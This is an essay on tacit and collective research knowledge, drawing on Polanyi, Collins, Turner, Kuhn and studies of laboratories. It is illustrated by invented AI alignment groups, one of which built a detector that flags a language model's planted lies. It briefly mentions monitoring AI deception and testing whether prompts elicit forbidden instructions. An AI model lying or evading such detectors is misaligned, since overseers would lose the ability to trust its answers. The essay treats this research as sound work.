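# Collective research judgement that archives and transcripts do not capture

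## What is the collective knowledge of a research group?

The collective knowledge of a research group is the shared understanding its members use to choose problems, assess results and criticise one another's work. They record some of it in papers, code and notes, but much of it stays in habits they pick up by working side by side. Philosophers and sociologists of science have argued since the 1950s over how much of the knowledge in such habits can be written down. The answer affects how much of a group's knowledge written records could preserve after the group closes.

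In an invented but ordinary case, six people work for four years on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. When their money runs out, they take other jobs, leaving behind eleven papers, a code repository, thousands of chat messages and transcripts of their weekly meetings. Five years later, a newcomer with funds for one project finds two that the group never finished. One is a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags deceptive answers. In the last draft, it caught 94 per cent of the lies the researchers planted. The other is a training method meant to make models admit uncertainty, with patchy results and a write-up that stops mid-section. The transcripts show the group losing enthusiasm for the detector and spending its last months on the training method. In one meeting, someone says the detector results look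 "like March again", two people laugh, and the conversation moves on.

The newcomer can read every word of this and still not know which project to resume. She does not know whether the members thought planted lies were a problem worth solving or only an easy stand-in for the lies a capable model might produce unprompted. She also cannot tell whether they considered 94 per cent a good result or the sort of high score they had learned to distrust. She cannot interpret their criticism either, because the laugh may have been a joke or a refutation that everyone in the room understood.

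She has the record, which is everything the group left behind in stored form, but not the group's research judgement, which is the ability to tell which problems, approaches and results are worth pursuing or accepting. Many researchers call this research taste. The AI Alignment Forum's *Research Taste*, a reference page on a discussion site for the field, describes it as an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. The page also links to essays in which alignment researchers explain how they select projects and form their views, so people in the field do try to put their taste into words. How far such attempts can succeed depends on what kind of knowledge taste is.

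### Tacit and codified knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from physical skills. A man can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how he keeps his balance, and even while holding a wrong theory of it. He attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments, which he is aware of only through their effect on the ride. Polanyi calls the first kind of knowing focal and the second subsidiary, and he argues that nobody can know the same thing in both ways at once. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. People can describe what they attend to, but they can describe what they merely rely on badly or not at all.

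On this account, intellectual judgement has the same structure. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi thinks the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside. His other example is recognising faces. The British police of his day kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness. The likeness served only as one clue among others, though the witness might recognise the man himself at a glance. A researcher who feels that something is wrong with a graph is judging in a similar way to the physician and the witness.

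Polanyi also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but when asked which syllables these were, they named the wrong ones. If members of a research group are sometimes similarly mistaken about the basis for their own verdicts, even an accurate transcript may preserve a wrong explanation of a sound judgement.

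Codified knowledge is knowledge set down in papers, code, manuals or other records that others can use. The boundary between tacit and codified knowledge can move. Polanyi grants that motion studies identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and that this helps in training, but he denies that a list of these acts amounts to the skill, because the pupil must still discover how to coordinate them. Teaching a definition by pointing at instances leaves a similar gap, because learners have to see for themselves what the instances have in common. Polanyi extends the point to all explicit statements, which convey nothing to a reader who does not already understand how they bear on experience. So a paper from the defunct group is codified knowledge only for a reader who already has a good deal of the understanding it relies on.

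An apprentice closes the gap by watching and copying. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces a passage in which Polanyi says that the apprentice picks up rules of the art that even the master does not explicitly know. The six alignment researchers learned from one another in this way, but the newcomer has nobody to watch.

### Relational, somatic and collective

Polanyi wrote mainly about the individual knower. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, asked instead how knowledge passes between people and between groups. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he argues that the word "tacit" covers three different things, which he calls relational, somatic and collective.

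Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken only because people keep secrets or do not realise what somebody else needs to hear. Collins found an example in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a new design of carbon dioxide laser that American laboratories already had working. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, recounts that nobody copied the laser from written sources alone, and that every scientist who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact. For example, the inductance of the lead at the top of the apparatus mattered. Builders who copied an existing laser made this lead short, and so got the inductance right without knowing why.

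Collins (2001) describes several ways laboratories can fail to share or notice this sort of knowledge. Two parties may attend to different variables in a difficult experiment, so one does not think to mention a step and the other does not know to ask about it. A visitor may also pick up a habit from a host without either of them noticing. Once somebody notices, a sentence is usually enough to record it. Thornton objects that the short lead is a strange example of knowledge, since the builders were just copying and apparently no one knew anything about it. That seems right as a matter of definition, and it makes the position of a disbanded group slightly worse, because a useful practice can be lost without any former member ever having been able to report it in an interview.

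Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Riders struggle to describe how they balance, but science can describe it. Polanyi gave a formula, which Thornton quotes from Collins: to correct an angle of imbalance α at speed v, steer a curve towards the side of the imbalance with a radius r proportional to v²/α. Humans can't ride by following this formula, but Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might, so he counts the knowledge as explicable. Alignment researchers work mostly at keyboards and whiteboards, so they probably have little knowledge of this kind to lose.

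Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by taking part in that community's life. Kiesling's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* quotes a magazine essay in which Collins points out that cycling in traffic requires such knowledge, because the cyclist must understand unspoken conventions of the road, which differ between places and change over time. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins adds a case closer to research. He says a machine can take over much of what a master baker does, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The newcomer's puzzle about the 94 per cent is a question of that sort.

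Collins says the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to a learner, which is why earlier writers, himself included, failed to distinguish them. The remark about March shows how they mix. Perhaps the members discovered in March that the detector was responding to the length of an answer and not to its honesty. That fact is relational knowledge, and one email to a former member would recover it. The ability to recognize the same kind of problem in a new result is harder to convey by email.

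### Why only the collective kind is said to resist writing

Relational knowledge can be written down if a willing speaker is asked the right question, and somatic knowledge can be written down by a physiologist or an engineer. Collins thinks there is no comparable way to write down collective knowledge. His main example is language. No single speaker decides what counts as correct English, because English speakers as a group keep changing it. A written rule records the convention at one date, and its reader must still be able to tell when it applies and when a competent speaker would break it. Writing down that ability raises the same problem again.

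He says that relational and somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle, but that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". He means that small steps from present understanding will not make it explicit, though he allows that some genius may one day find a scientific explanation of social life.

Taber (2013), a specialist in science education, argues in the review *Personal or Collective Knowledge* that if people can detect the cues that tell them what is appropriate in a context, then somebody could in principle identify those cues, codify them and program them into a machine. Taber also doubts that a society holds knowledge separately from the brains of its members, and Turner, in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, likewise opposes Collins on this point. Whoever is right, the practical worry about closed groups rests only on the more modest claim that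 newcomers learn such standards by taking part, and that nobody has yet shown an equally good way to learn them from documents.

In the 2010 position, as Taber quotes it, Collins writes that we know of no way to make machines that possess collective knowledge "or even mimic it". The claim about mimicry is hard to defend now that language models converse fluently. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that these models learn language in a much more human way than earlier programs did, and that they may keep up with changing knowledge by learning from the internet. He still holds that membership of a group depends on tacit knowledge that bodies of information cannot straightforwardly replace. An archive is a body of information and, unlike the internet, it stopped growing when the group closed.

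The same paper contains a useful test of what makes a group. Members of a group in Collins's sense share tacit understandings that a real member could use to expose an impostor through questioning. People with brown hair form only a set, because an impostor could join them by lying. Groups nest inside one another, as gravitational-wave physicists sit within physics and physics within science. The six alignment researchers therefore shared much of what they knew with machine learning at large or with other alignment researchers, and a newcomer trained in those fields already has it. The loss to worry about is that of the standards particular to the six, which a rival group would not have applied.

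### Recovering results and recovering judgement

The newcomer has recovered the group's results if she can state, check and reuse what it found, as she does when she reruns the old code and gets 94 per cent again. To recover its judgement, she needs to be able to assess a case the group never saw. Suppose she runs the detector on a model released after the group closed, and it catches 97 per cent. The group left no assessment of that result. Someone with the group's judgement would know whether to be pleased or to ask for another control experiment, and which one.

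Reconstitution means recovering a lost group's ability to judge new cases, as opposed to knowing its past results. It can be partial, since someone might regain the group's ability to spot a bad experiment but not its sense of which problems matter. It is also hard to verify, because the people who could confirm that the group would have made the same judgement are gone or have spent five years absorbing the standards of other workplaces.

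A faithful reconstitution does not guarantee a correct answer either. Taber recalls that the physicist Robert Millikan, measuring the charge on the electron, discarded many runs without giving substantive reasons, and that his value came out much closer to the one physicists now accept than it would have if he had kept them. But when cold fusion was announced, many laboratories reported replicating it, and most of those results were later withdrawn. Only corroboration from elsewhere could show which hunches were sound. Reconstituting the alignment group would bring back its blind spots along with its skill, and the newcomer may have reason to want the group's opinion without being bound by it.

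### Why alignment research is exposed

The simplest reason a research group can lose its collective knowledge is that the group is small. A practitioner is someone who does the research and whose work is corrected by results and by colleagues. If one of six practitioners leaves, the other five can correct the replacement, but if all six leave within a month, nobody is left to do so. In a large field, many laboratories share the same customs and teach them to students every year. When only one small team pursues a research direction, no other group keeps its customs.

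Much of the work has few agreed measures of success, which makes it hard to notice when a researcher lacks the group's judgement. A physicist who lacked some tacit knowledge needed to build a laser found out quickly, because the laser didn't work. A method for keeping future, more capable systems honest can't be tested that way, because those systems don't exist yet. Researchers therefore experiment on stand-ins, such as planted lies, and deciding whether a stand-in is fair also takes research judgement. A newcomer without that judgement could produce respectable-looking results for years without learning that the original group would have dismissed them. The risk is lower in some parts of the field. For example, someone testing whether a prompt can make a model give forbidden instructions gets a fairly clear answer the same afternoon.

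Groups also drop research directions that somebody may want to resume. An idea may fail on its merits, the available models may be too weak to test it, or the grant may end. These cases look much alike in a repository because the files stop changing in all of them. Better models or new funding would justify a return only in the last two cases, and by then the people who knew why the work stopped may be doing something else.

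A group can use a language model in two ways to let the newcomer question such an archive. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which here would be the group's messages, reviews and transcripts. This changes the model's parameters so that its answers come to resemble the examples, even when none of them is in the prompt. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. The system searches the archive for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which composes an answer from them. If the newcomer asked about March, a retrieval system could find the meeting in which the detector went wrong, provided that someone recorded it. For a question about the 97 per cent, it could find only older cases, and the model would have to judge whether the new one was like them.

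## Does a group know anything that its members do not?

Suppose another alignment group of five has spent three years studying whether the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers is what actually produces the answer. Four of them then leave within a month for better-paid jobs. The remaining member hires four people with good general training in machine learning and tries to restart the work. One recruit soon shows him that her method for spotting misleading reasoning is right in 91 per cent of cases, but in only 84 per cent when she rewords the questions. The old group would have argued for twenty minutes about whether the seven-point fall mattered and then settled on an answer, but now he has to decide by himself.

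How much of the old group's judgement he can teach depends on where that judgement was held. If it belonged to the group as a whole (a view Harry Collins has defended), he could only draw on it while the group existed, and it may fade now that the group has gone. If it consisted of the five members' individual habits (a view the philosopher Stephen Turner has defended), he still has his own, which the other four helped to form. If the members had divided the knowledge among themselves (an idea from the psychologist Daniel Wegner), he has his share and remembers who held the rest.

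### Knowledge on loan from the community

Collins's case for collective tacit knowledge goes back to his study of the TEA laser. In the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), he recalls that his 1971 master's dissertation described learning to build the laser as more like learning a language than gathering separate pieces of information. He later decided that much of the knowledge those builders lacked was merely relational, but he still used language as his model for collective knowledge.

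The argument starts from actions whose correctness depends on the social setting. As Taber reports from Collins's 2010 book, a soldier can learn to salute by drilling one fixed response, but nobody can learn how close to walk to a stranger without seeming rude that way. The right distance differs between societies and changes over time, and no written rules specify it.

No individual sets the standard in language or in traffic. A cyclist who moves from Amsterdam to Hanoi can still balance, but at first she can't ride safely in traffic. She hasn't changed, but the other people on the road behave differently and expect different things. Collins concludes that the knowledge belongs to the community and that individuals can only "borrow" it (quoted in Kiesling). In the 2010 book he calls the individual a "temporary and leaky repository" of collective knowledge. He also describes all the brains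 that speech connects as one big neural network. He argues that the distance between two people's heads doesn't rule this out, because the gaps between neurons in a single brain are also huge on the scale of an atom.

He applies the same reasoning to skilled performance. A martial artist could win a bout by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, because the criteria for a right move are collective. The recruit's question about the seven points looks similar. More measurements would show how reliable the figure is, but not whether work with such a weakness can still count as good.

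Taber accepts that people need a society to learn such things, but does not accept that the knowledge is located in society. Collins compares the individual to a parasite on the collectivity. Taber replies that removing all the parasites would leave no host, since the collectivity consists of those individuals and has no source of knowledge except their brains. Taber also finds the comparison between people and neurons weak. Signals pass between neurons without interpretation, whereas a speaker has to put a thought into words and a listener has to interpret them using a slightly different version of the language.

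The examples of language and traffic are also persuasive partly because they involve so many people. Any four English speakers could fall silent without affecting the language, so it is natural to think of English as something beyond its individual speakers. In a group of five, though, each member is a fifth of the community. What the group would accept depends on what its members think and who usually gives way to whom, and it isn't obvious what else there is to know.

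Still, Collins's view has an implication for the survivor. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, hold that a community needs both talk and practice to develop its understanding of the world, while a single person can acquire that understanding through talk alone. They imagine a lion cub that can converse and grows up among people. It could learn to talk about chairs as humans do, even though its legs are not suited to sitting on them, because the people around it use chairs. They suggest that the fluency of someone who has only the talk would atrophy or become distorted without regular contact with people who practise, though they add that this needs testing.

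The survivor is better off than the lion, because he still runs experiments. But he has lost the four people who used to object when his standards drifted. If Collins is right, the survivor can teach recruits the most in the first few months, by working and arguing alongside them. After that, he will increasingly teach them his own opinions or those of the wider field around him. An archive could not replace him, just as a grammar book cannot settle what counts as correct English. It could record the relational part, such as why the group stopped using a certain set of test questions. To learn the rest, the recruits would have to join people who still work by the old standards, and he is the only one left.

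### Similar habits without a shared object

Turner thinks the examples don't establish Collins's claim. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, he argues that writers on the subject routinely confuse the social with the collective. A social fact concerns how people interact, such as the five researchers reading one another's drafts and objecting to weak controls. A collective fact would concern the group as a single thing, for example that it had one standard for controls that all five shared. Turner objects that Collins, like many philosophers before him, treats evidence of interaction as proof of a collective fact.

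The fuller argument comes from Turner's 1994 book *The Social Theory of Practices*, which he summarises in *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013). Believers in shared practices usually reason that people could not communicate without a common framework, so they must have one. Turner traces this form of argument to the neo-Kantians, German philosophers who asked what anyone must presuppose for knowledge to be possible. He does not dispute that explicit rules need something tacit to supplement them, but he argues that the supplement need not be the same in everybody.

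If every member of a group held the same framework, each would have to acquire it somehow. Turner asks how a complex framework that nobody can state could pass between people without error, when even explicit communication is full of errors, and he calls such transmission "little short of magical". People perceive only what others say and do, and they can imitate that without reproducing whatever lies behind it. He notes that millions of people watch Tiger Woods swing a golf club, and none of them has copied the swing exactly.

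Mirror neurons are nerve cells that fire both when a person makes a movement and when she sees somebody else make it. Turner doubts that they supply the missing mechanism, because mirroring works only on what people can see or hear, and nothing ensures that different people's copies match. Dancers and non-dancers mirror different things when they watch the same movement.

His alternative is that each person forms habits from the feedback she happens to receive. Training can make people perform alike, but that doesn't show that they have the same tacit habits. Learning from experience produces even more variety, since nobody controls the feedback. Two members of the old group might both have rejected any result that fell by seven points, one because an effect of wording had once fooled her, and the other because he expected reviewers to complain. They could have agreed for years, and would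 have disagreed only over a result that had the same flaw but that reviewers were sure to like.

Collins's *Refining the Tacit* (2013) appeared in the same journal issue as Turner's critique. Two years earlier, in the Polanyi Society's periodical, Collins had set out the assumption that Turner attacks. He uses the social to explain other things without trying to explain the social itself. He compares the social to gravity as Newton conceived it, which nobody could see or touch and which acted mysteriously at a distance, but whose effects were evident.

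Newton did lack a mechanism, but his theory of gravity won acceptance because it predicted the motions of planets and moons. A defender of collective knowledge ought likewise to name something that it predicts and that similar individual habits do not. Language and traffic are not such cases, because many people who constantly adjust to one another would also produce a shifting standard that no individual controls. Another of Collins's principles helps his critic. Turner reports in the *Introduction* to his collection *Understanding the Tacit* that, for Collins, the fact that one thing can do another's job implies nothing about whether the two work alike inside. Collins has machines and human skills in mind, but the same must be true of two researchers who reach the same verdict.

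Turner admits that his view could be refuted, because it places practices in people's brains and so has to fit what scientists discover about how brains learn. It also has to explain why scientific traditions are hard to transplant. Polanyi observed that equipment and a little training are not enough to start a tradition where none exists, and Turner connects this with the custom of hiring junior scientists from laboratories where they have used a technique themselves. Habits acquired only through long practice with correction would account for both facts.

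On this view the group never had a single standard, so the survivor could not have had it either. He has his own habits, shaped by four colleagues' criticism, and he can criticize the recruits' work as those colleagues criticized his. After enough correction, the recruits will reach verdicts much like his, though their reasons will vary. Any habits of the other four that he did not pick up left with them. The rebuilt group will therefore resemble the survivor more than the old group.

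An archive would have to hold a great many of the old group's corrections. For each case, it should show what somebody first proposed, what a colleague objected to, what the proposer did next and how it turned out. A recruit could then attempt each case before reading on. Finished papers would help her much less, because their authors have removed the mistakes. Even a complete archive would have a serious limitation, because it would contain no replies to her own mistakes.

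Turner also describes how a practice can arise with no tradition behind it. American Indians may have learned to ride with little or nothing taken from European horsemanship. Having horses was enough for them to develop skills and a new way of life. Recruits who inherited only the old group's code might likewise become expert at using it. Their judgement could be as good as their predecessors' or better, but they could not learn from it what their predecessors would have thought of the seven points.

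### Knowing who knows what

Collins and Turner disagree about what members have in common, but researchers on a small team often know different things. Wegner first analysed this arrangement, especially in couples, and called it transactive memory. Each person remembers different things and also knows who remembers what. If one partner knows when the car insurance runs out, the other need only know whom to ask. Together they can use more information than either could remember alone. In this sense a group can know something that no single member knows, and this doesn't require the group to have a mind of its own.

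Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, tested whether such a system improves a group's work. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or individually. A week later, everyone returned to recall the procedure and build a radio in same-gender groups of three. Those who had trained in groups kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios.

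The people who had trained together also already knew one another, and familiarity alone might make a group more relaxed or more willing to work. Liang and colleagues studied videotapes of the sessions and concluded that group training helped mainly by fostering transactive memory. Researchers in this area look for three signs of transactive memory: members specialise in remembering different parts of the task, work together efficiently, and trust one another's knowledge of it. Specialisation is the strongest evidence of the three, since people who merely got on well might also cooperate smoothly and trust each other.

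In a later review of laboratory and field research, Lewis and Herndon (2011) also report a consistent positive relationship between transactive memory and the performance of work groups. In the field studies, good performance could also strengthen transactive memory, because success gives colleagues a reason to trust each other.

Building a radio takes little research judgement, because an instructor can teach the correct procedure. The study *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer* comes closer to what the recruits need. It found that groups were more likely to develop an abstract understanding of a domain if they already had a transactive memory and had worked on two tasks in that domain. If research groups behave similarly, a working division of knowledge may help members judge unfamiliar cases as well as remember old ones.

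Suppose the four people who left had different specialities. One handled the statistics, one wrote the test questions, one maintained the training code, and one knew which published results had failed to hold up. The one who stayed read the model's outputs by hand, and he can teach the recruits to do that thoroughly. He can teach them little about the other four subjects except whom to ask. When the recruit brings him her seven points, he remembers that the colleague who wrote the questions always settled such matters, but he doesn't remember how. That memory is still useful if he can reach his former colleague.

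A suitable archive would contain each specialist's part, preferably in that person's own words, and an index of whose opinion the group trusted on each subject. Without the index, a reader of the transcripts could easily give a casual remark about statistics the same weight as the statistician's considered objection. The recruits would also need their own division of labour, and the radio experiment gives some reason to train them together from the start.

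### Where the predictions come apart

For a group as small as five, individual habits and a division of labour seem to explain everything Collins describes, and with fewer assumptions. His warning about upkeep still applies, though, even if there is no knowledge held by the group itself. If colleagues keep one another's habits in line by criticism, those habits will drift once the criticism stops. Collins and Turner would therefore both want the survivor to start working with his recruits quickly. They differ more over the archive. On Turner's account, a richer record of corrections can keep improving a learner's performance, whereas Collins holds that no quantity of documents can replace membership of the group.

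A group that expects to lose members could investigate its own case while everyone is still there. Somebody would separately show the five members twenty results that none of them had seen, including a few very odd ones. For each result, members would write down a verdict, their reasons, and the name of any colleague whose opinion they would want first. Agreement on the ordinary results but not on the odd ones would fit Turner's account, because feedback can align habits only in cases like those that have come up before. If the members also agreed on the odd results, and for the same reasons, that would be harder for Turner to explain and would give Collins some support. If they mostly named a colleague instead of giving a firm verdict, the group would be relying heavily on transactive memory.

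Collins could fairly object that five private opinions are not the group's opinion. The members should therefore discuss each result after writing down their own opinions, and record what they decide. They might regularly reach a verdict that none of them had written down. If so, Turner could still describe this as a fact about interaction, but the survivor could not reproduce the group's judgement even if he knew everything that each colleague had thought.

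## How do research groups choose problems, set standards and criticise work?

Collins and Turner disagree about where a group's judgement resides, but neither can learn from theory alone how scientists use it in an ordinary week. Sociologists and psychologists have studied this by asking scientists about particular decisions and by sitting in on their meetings. They mostly studied physicists and biologists, often in laboratories much larger than a five-person alignment team, so some details may not apply to such a team.

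### Deciding what to ignore

Researchers have time for only a few of the ideas that reach them, so they choose problems largely by discarding the others. One gravitational-wave physicist told Collins about a folder of some 800 papers they had downloaded but not had time to read.

Collins (2014), in *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, investigated how gravitational-wave physicists decide that a paper doesn't deserve their attention. Late in 2010, a physicist he calls John Clapham sent him an article from *Progress in Physics*. Clapham argued that LIGO and similar detectors, which use laser light to look for gravitational waves, could never work. The light in them travels through a vacuum, and he claimed that a wave would have an effect only if the light passed through a dielectric (an electrically insulating material). If he was right, a billion-dollar international effort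 had no chance of success. Clapham wrote from the physics department of an established university, and a physicist in the field told Collins that the article was professionally done.

Collins emailed Clapham's article and a questionnaire to a dozen scientists who worked on detecting gravitational waves, asking them to treat the article as if a colleague had sent it. Ten replied, five of them very senior. None had heard of the article or intended to study it further. Two knew of the journal, one knew of the author, and two would ask someone else's opinion. Only one, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss the argument on purely technical grounds, because he had once done calculations that contradicted it. Collins points out that those calculations relied on the premises Clapham was challenging.

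Collins then listed eight components of the physicists' judgement. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, attribute the first to Collins's own understanding of how science works and the other seven to the respondents. Collins's *Rejecting knowledge claims*, the working-paper version of the survey, suggests that the division is less clear. The questionnaire asked respondents whether they had heard of the journal, author and article, so nobody knows whether they would have offered those reasons unprompted. The component about style rests on Collins's own reasoning and one respondent's remark that the abstract protested too much.

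| Component of the judgement | Where it came from | What somebody could write down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training directs attention to some literature and away from the rest | Collins | A reading list, with regular revisions |
| 2. Tacit aspects of style | Collins, with one respondent's remark | Examples of suspicious writing, but hardly a test |
| 3. The reader has never heard of the journal | Respondents, answering a direct question | A list of journals that specialists know |
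| 4. The reader has never heard of the author | Respondents, answering a direct question | A list of names |
| 5. The reader has never come across this article or similar ones by the author | Respondents, answering direct questions | A record of what specialists read and cite |
| 6. The author has little record of scientific accomplishment | Respondents, some after a web search | A count of publications, once someone has said which ones matter |
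| 7. The same few people write for the journal and cite one another | Respondents | A self-citation index with a cut-off |
| 8. It is a typical attack on relativity, and such attacks are past their sell-by date | Respondents | A dated list of exhausted disputes |

An insider would have to write most of these rules. Collins had been studying gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, yet he could use only the last component himself. He hadn't heard of the journal or the author either, but he couldn't count that against the paper because he didn't know what a physicist would normally have heard of. An experienced physicist from another field searched the web for Clapham and saw no obvious warning signs. Even the self-citation index is hard to apply. One respondent pointed out that Collins's own paper cited its author about as often as Clapham's did, so a cut-off that caught one would catch both.

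Once insiders have made the lists, though, an outsider could learn quite a lot from them. Moderators at the field's main preprint server send some submissions to a general physics category that specialists take less seriously. Clapham had posted more than 50 papers on the server, and the latest 40 were all in that category. Anyone who knew what the category meant could have predicted the ten replies without understanding the physics. Collins himself thinks outsiders could learn about the experts' criteria and so judge what they find online more carefully.

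Such lists work less well when the experts make exceptions, as they did for Joseph Weber. He had claimed to detect gravitational waves with a fairly cheap apparatus, and other physicists eventually rejected the claim. They ignored a paper he published in 1996. But they had formally refuted his earlier claims about the sensitivity of detectors, because those claims put LIGO's funding at risk, and neutrino scientists had considered another of his ideas before rejecting it. A rule based on the author's record would have treated all three the same way. Physicists also have no agreed point at which to stop considering an idea. One senior theorist went on considering attacks on relativity until the mid-1990s, when most of his colleagues had been ignoring them for decades.

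Collins did not select the survey's sample carefully, because he holds that every member of such a community represents a collectivity with a shared language. That assumes much of what Turner denies, which weakens the survey as evidence in their dispute. All ten physicists declined to study the article, but it was an easy case for them, and people with quite different habits might also agree about it. Harder cases arise among insiders. In Boing Boing's interview *The scientist who studies scientists* (2011), Collins describes a scientific controversy in which people had to make about 25 choices to decide which side they were on. They could not calculate the answers from the data, so they fell back on philosophical preferences and traditions.

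Turning down a fringe paper is also much easier than choosing between respectable projects. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) addresses that choice more directly, through interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The interviewees described a cycle in which many people apply an influential paper's method to one task after another. When the easy gains run out, others examine the method's flaws or look for a new one. Most interviewees gave the early work low status because it was obvious and likely to succeed. One joked that their own most cited papers were examples of it.

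If the joke is even partly true, anyone who inferred the field's taste from citation counts would get some of it backwards. The interviewees also disagreed about where particular projects belonged. Some saw training ever larger models as a reliable recipe that needed little beyond hardware. A minority thought more highly of it because they found the results surprising and the engineering hard. Both camps valued surprise and difficulty, so writing those values down would not have settled their disagreement.

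### Learning what a good result looks like

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that scientists learn their standards mainly from examples. In a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he called the solved problems that students meet in textbooks, laboratories and examinations "exemplars". He noted that physics students often read a chapter, believe they have understood it, and then can't do the exercises at the end. They know the law but don't yet see how the new problem resembles one they have already solved.

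Kuhn's example was Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. For a falling stone it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and s the distance fallen. For a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), where l is the length of the pendulum and θ its angle from the vertical. Knowing the law isn't enough for a student to get from one physical situation to the other. By working through many such problems, she learns to pick out the forces, masses and accelerations in a situation that no textbook has described.

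A small research group also builds up its own exemplars. When someone in the first alignment group said the detector results looked "like March again", the others compared the new graph with a failure they all remembered. To use that failure as the group did, a newcomer would need to know which later results the group thought resembled it, and which looked similar but did not worry them. Kuhn's account, like Turner's, is therefore a reason to prefer an archive of worked cases to a list of criteria.

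Judges who have learned from different exemplars may use the same words to mean different things. For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied twelve panels that awarded research funding in the humanities and social sciences, interviewing members about their decisions and watching some of the panels deliberate. Members from every discipline said they wanted originality, but humanities scholars tended to mean an original approach, whereas social scientists more often meant a new method. The panels handled such differences partly through unwritten rules, such as deferring to the member who knew most about a proposal's subject. The word "original" in an old review therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know what the reviewer had learned to admire.

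A field can reduce its dependence on personal standards by agreeing on a test. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that natural language processing used to centre on a few American institutions, and that everyone at conferences knew one another. Researchers at that time judged a demonstration by whether any machine had done such a thing before. After the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked, came out in 1993, researchers began competing to improve their scores on it. Later, DARPA, the American defence research agency, made yearly measurements a condition of funding.

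The interviewees disagreed about whether this was an improvement. Some said that a common test brought people together and exposed elegant methods that did not work. Others said that funders had neglected promising ideas with poor early scores, including neural networks, and that a typical paper now aimed for another two per cent improvement. Nearly all thought benchmarks were increasingly insufficient, though many still considered them necessary. Some of these memories go back several decades, and some older interviewees may miss a time when they knew everyone. Still, the number of researchers publishing at the field's main venues grew from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, so they could hardly have kept relying on personal acquaintance.

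An alignment group of five or six people can keep its standards personal and may never need to state them. It will probably still report scores, such as the detector's 94 per cent, because reviewers expect them.

### What criticism changes

For *Managing Laboratory Work through Skepticism* (2001), Owen-Smith spent 11 months in 1996 and 1997 with an American neuroscience laboratory that studied the sense of smell in a species of moth. It employed 26 people, 18 of them active researchers, with training in nine disciplines. He interviewed 16 scientists and observed 23 meetings, most of them informal weekly gatherings. In his notes he counted 249 sceptical encounters, which he defined as public exchanges containing critical or directive comments about the details of a scientific claim.

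Two of these exchanges concerned the same choice of method. The researchers pushed a dye through particular hairs on a moth's antenna to trace which part of its brain receives their signals. They could use cobalt, which was slow but well understood, or dextrane, which was quicker but less familiar. When Frank, the second in command, described an undergraduate's work with dextrane, Jim, the director, suggested going back to cobalt. Frank answered that cobalt was a nuisance and took about six days, and that the student was extending earlier work. Jim let the matter drop, and the student went on using dextrane.

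Several weeks later, a graduate student called Caitlin showed images she had made with dextrane. Jim asked why she had not got the cobalt to work. She said, much as Frank had, that dextrane saved days. This time Jim persisted. He said dextrane introduced new variables because nobody knew whether it leaked out of the structure they wanted to examine, whereas they knew what cobalt did. Soon afterwards, Caitlin switched to cobalt.

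Owen-Smith concludes that the two exchanges taught everyone in the room how to choose a method and who had the standing to try an unproven one. Consistent with this, higher-status scientists criticised lower-status ones in 162 of the 249 encounters he counted, while the reverse happened in only 39. The other 48 were between people of similar status.

He goes further and argues that evaluations depended more on what people expected of a scientist than on the work itself. The counts alone can't establish that, because he had no independent measure of the quality of the work. Less experienced people may have made more mistakes. Jim also gave Caitlin a technical reason that may have been sound, and he may have trusted Frank to notice a leak that she would have missed. Either way, a transcript of the meetings would contain two opposite rulings on dextrane, which a reader who did not know the speakers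 could easily mistake for inconsistency or a change of policy.

Criticism altered other work in the laboratory less drastically. Patrick, a postdoctoral researcher, was devoting most of a talk to recordings of how cells reacted to odours. Jim told him that the separate branching of the receptors mattered more, and Patrick turned to the structure of the cells. Harry, a field ecologist with his own fellowship, claimed that moths tap flowers with their tongues before feeding, which challenged the laboratory's emphasis on smell. When asked how he knew the behaviour meant anything, he replied, "We don't", and said he was only sorting behaviours into classes. Owen-Smith notes that Harry still held to his claim. He had put it in a weaker form that the group could accept, and minutes that recorded only that form would have misrepresented what he believed.

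Meetings also let people voice standards they would be unlikely to print. When a researcher from another laboratory reported results that conflicted with the group's own, the technician defended the researcher's skill in chemistry. Jim agreed, but said that the head of her laboratory was "a bit too flamboyant with his methods". Everyone present learned to consider a result's source before deciding how far to trust it.

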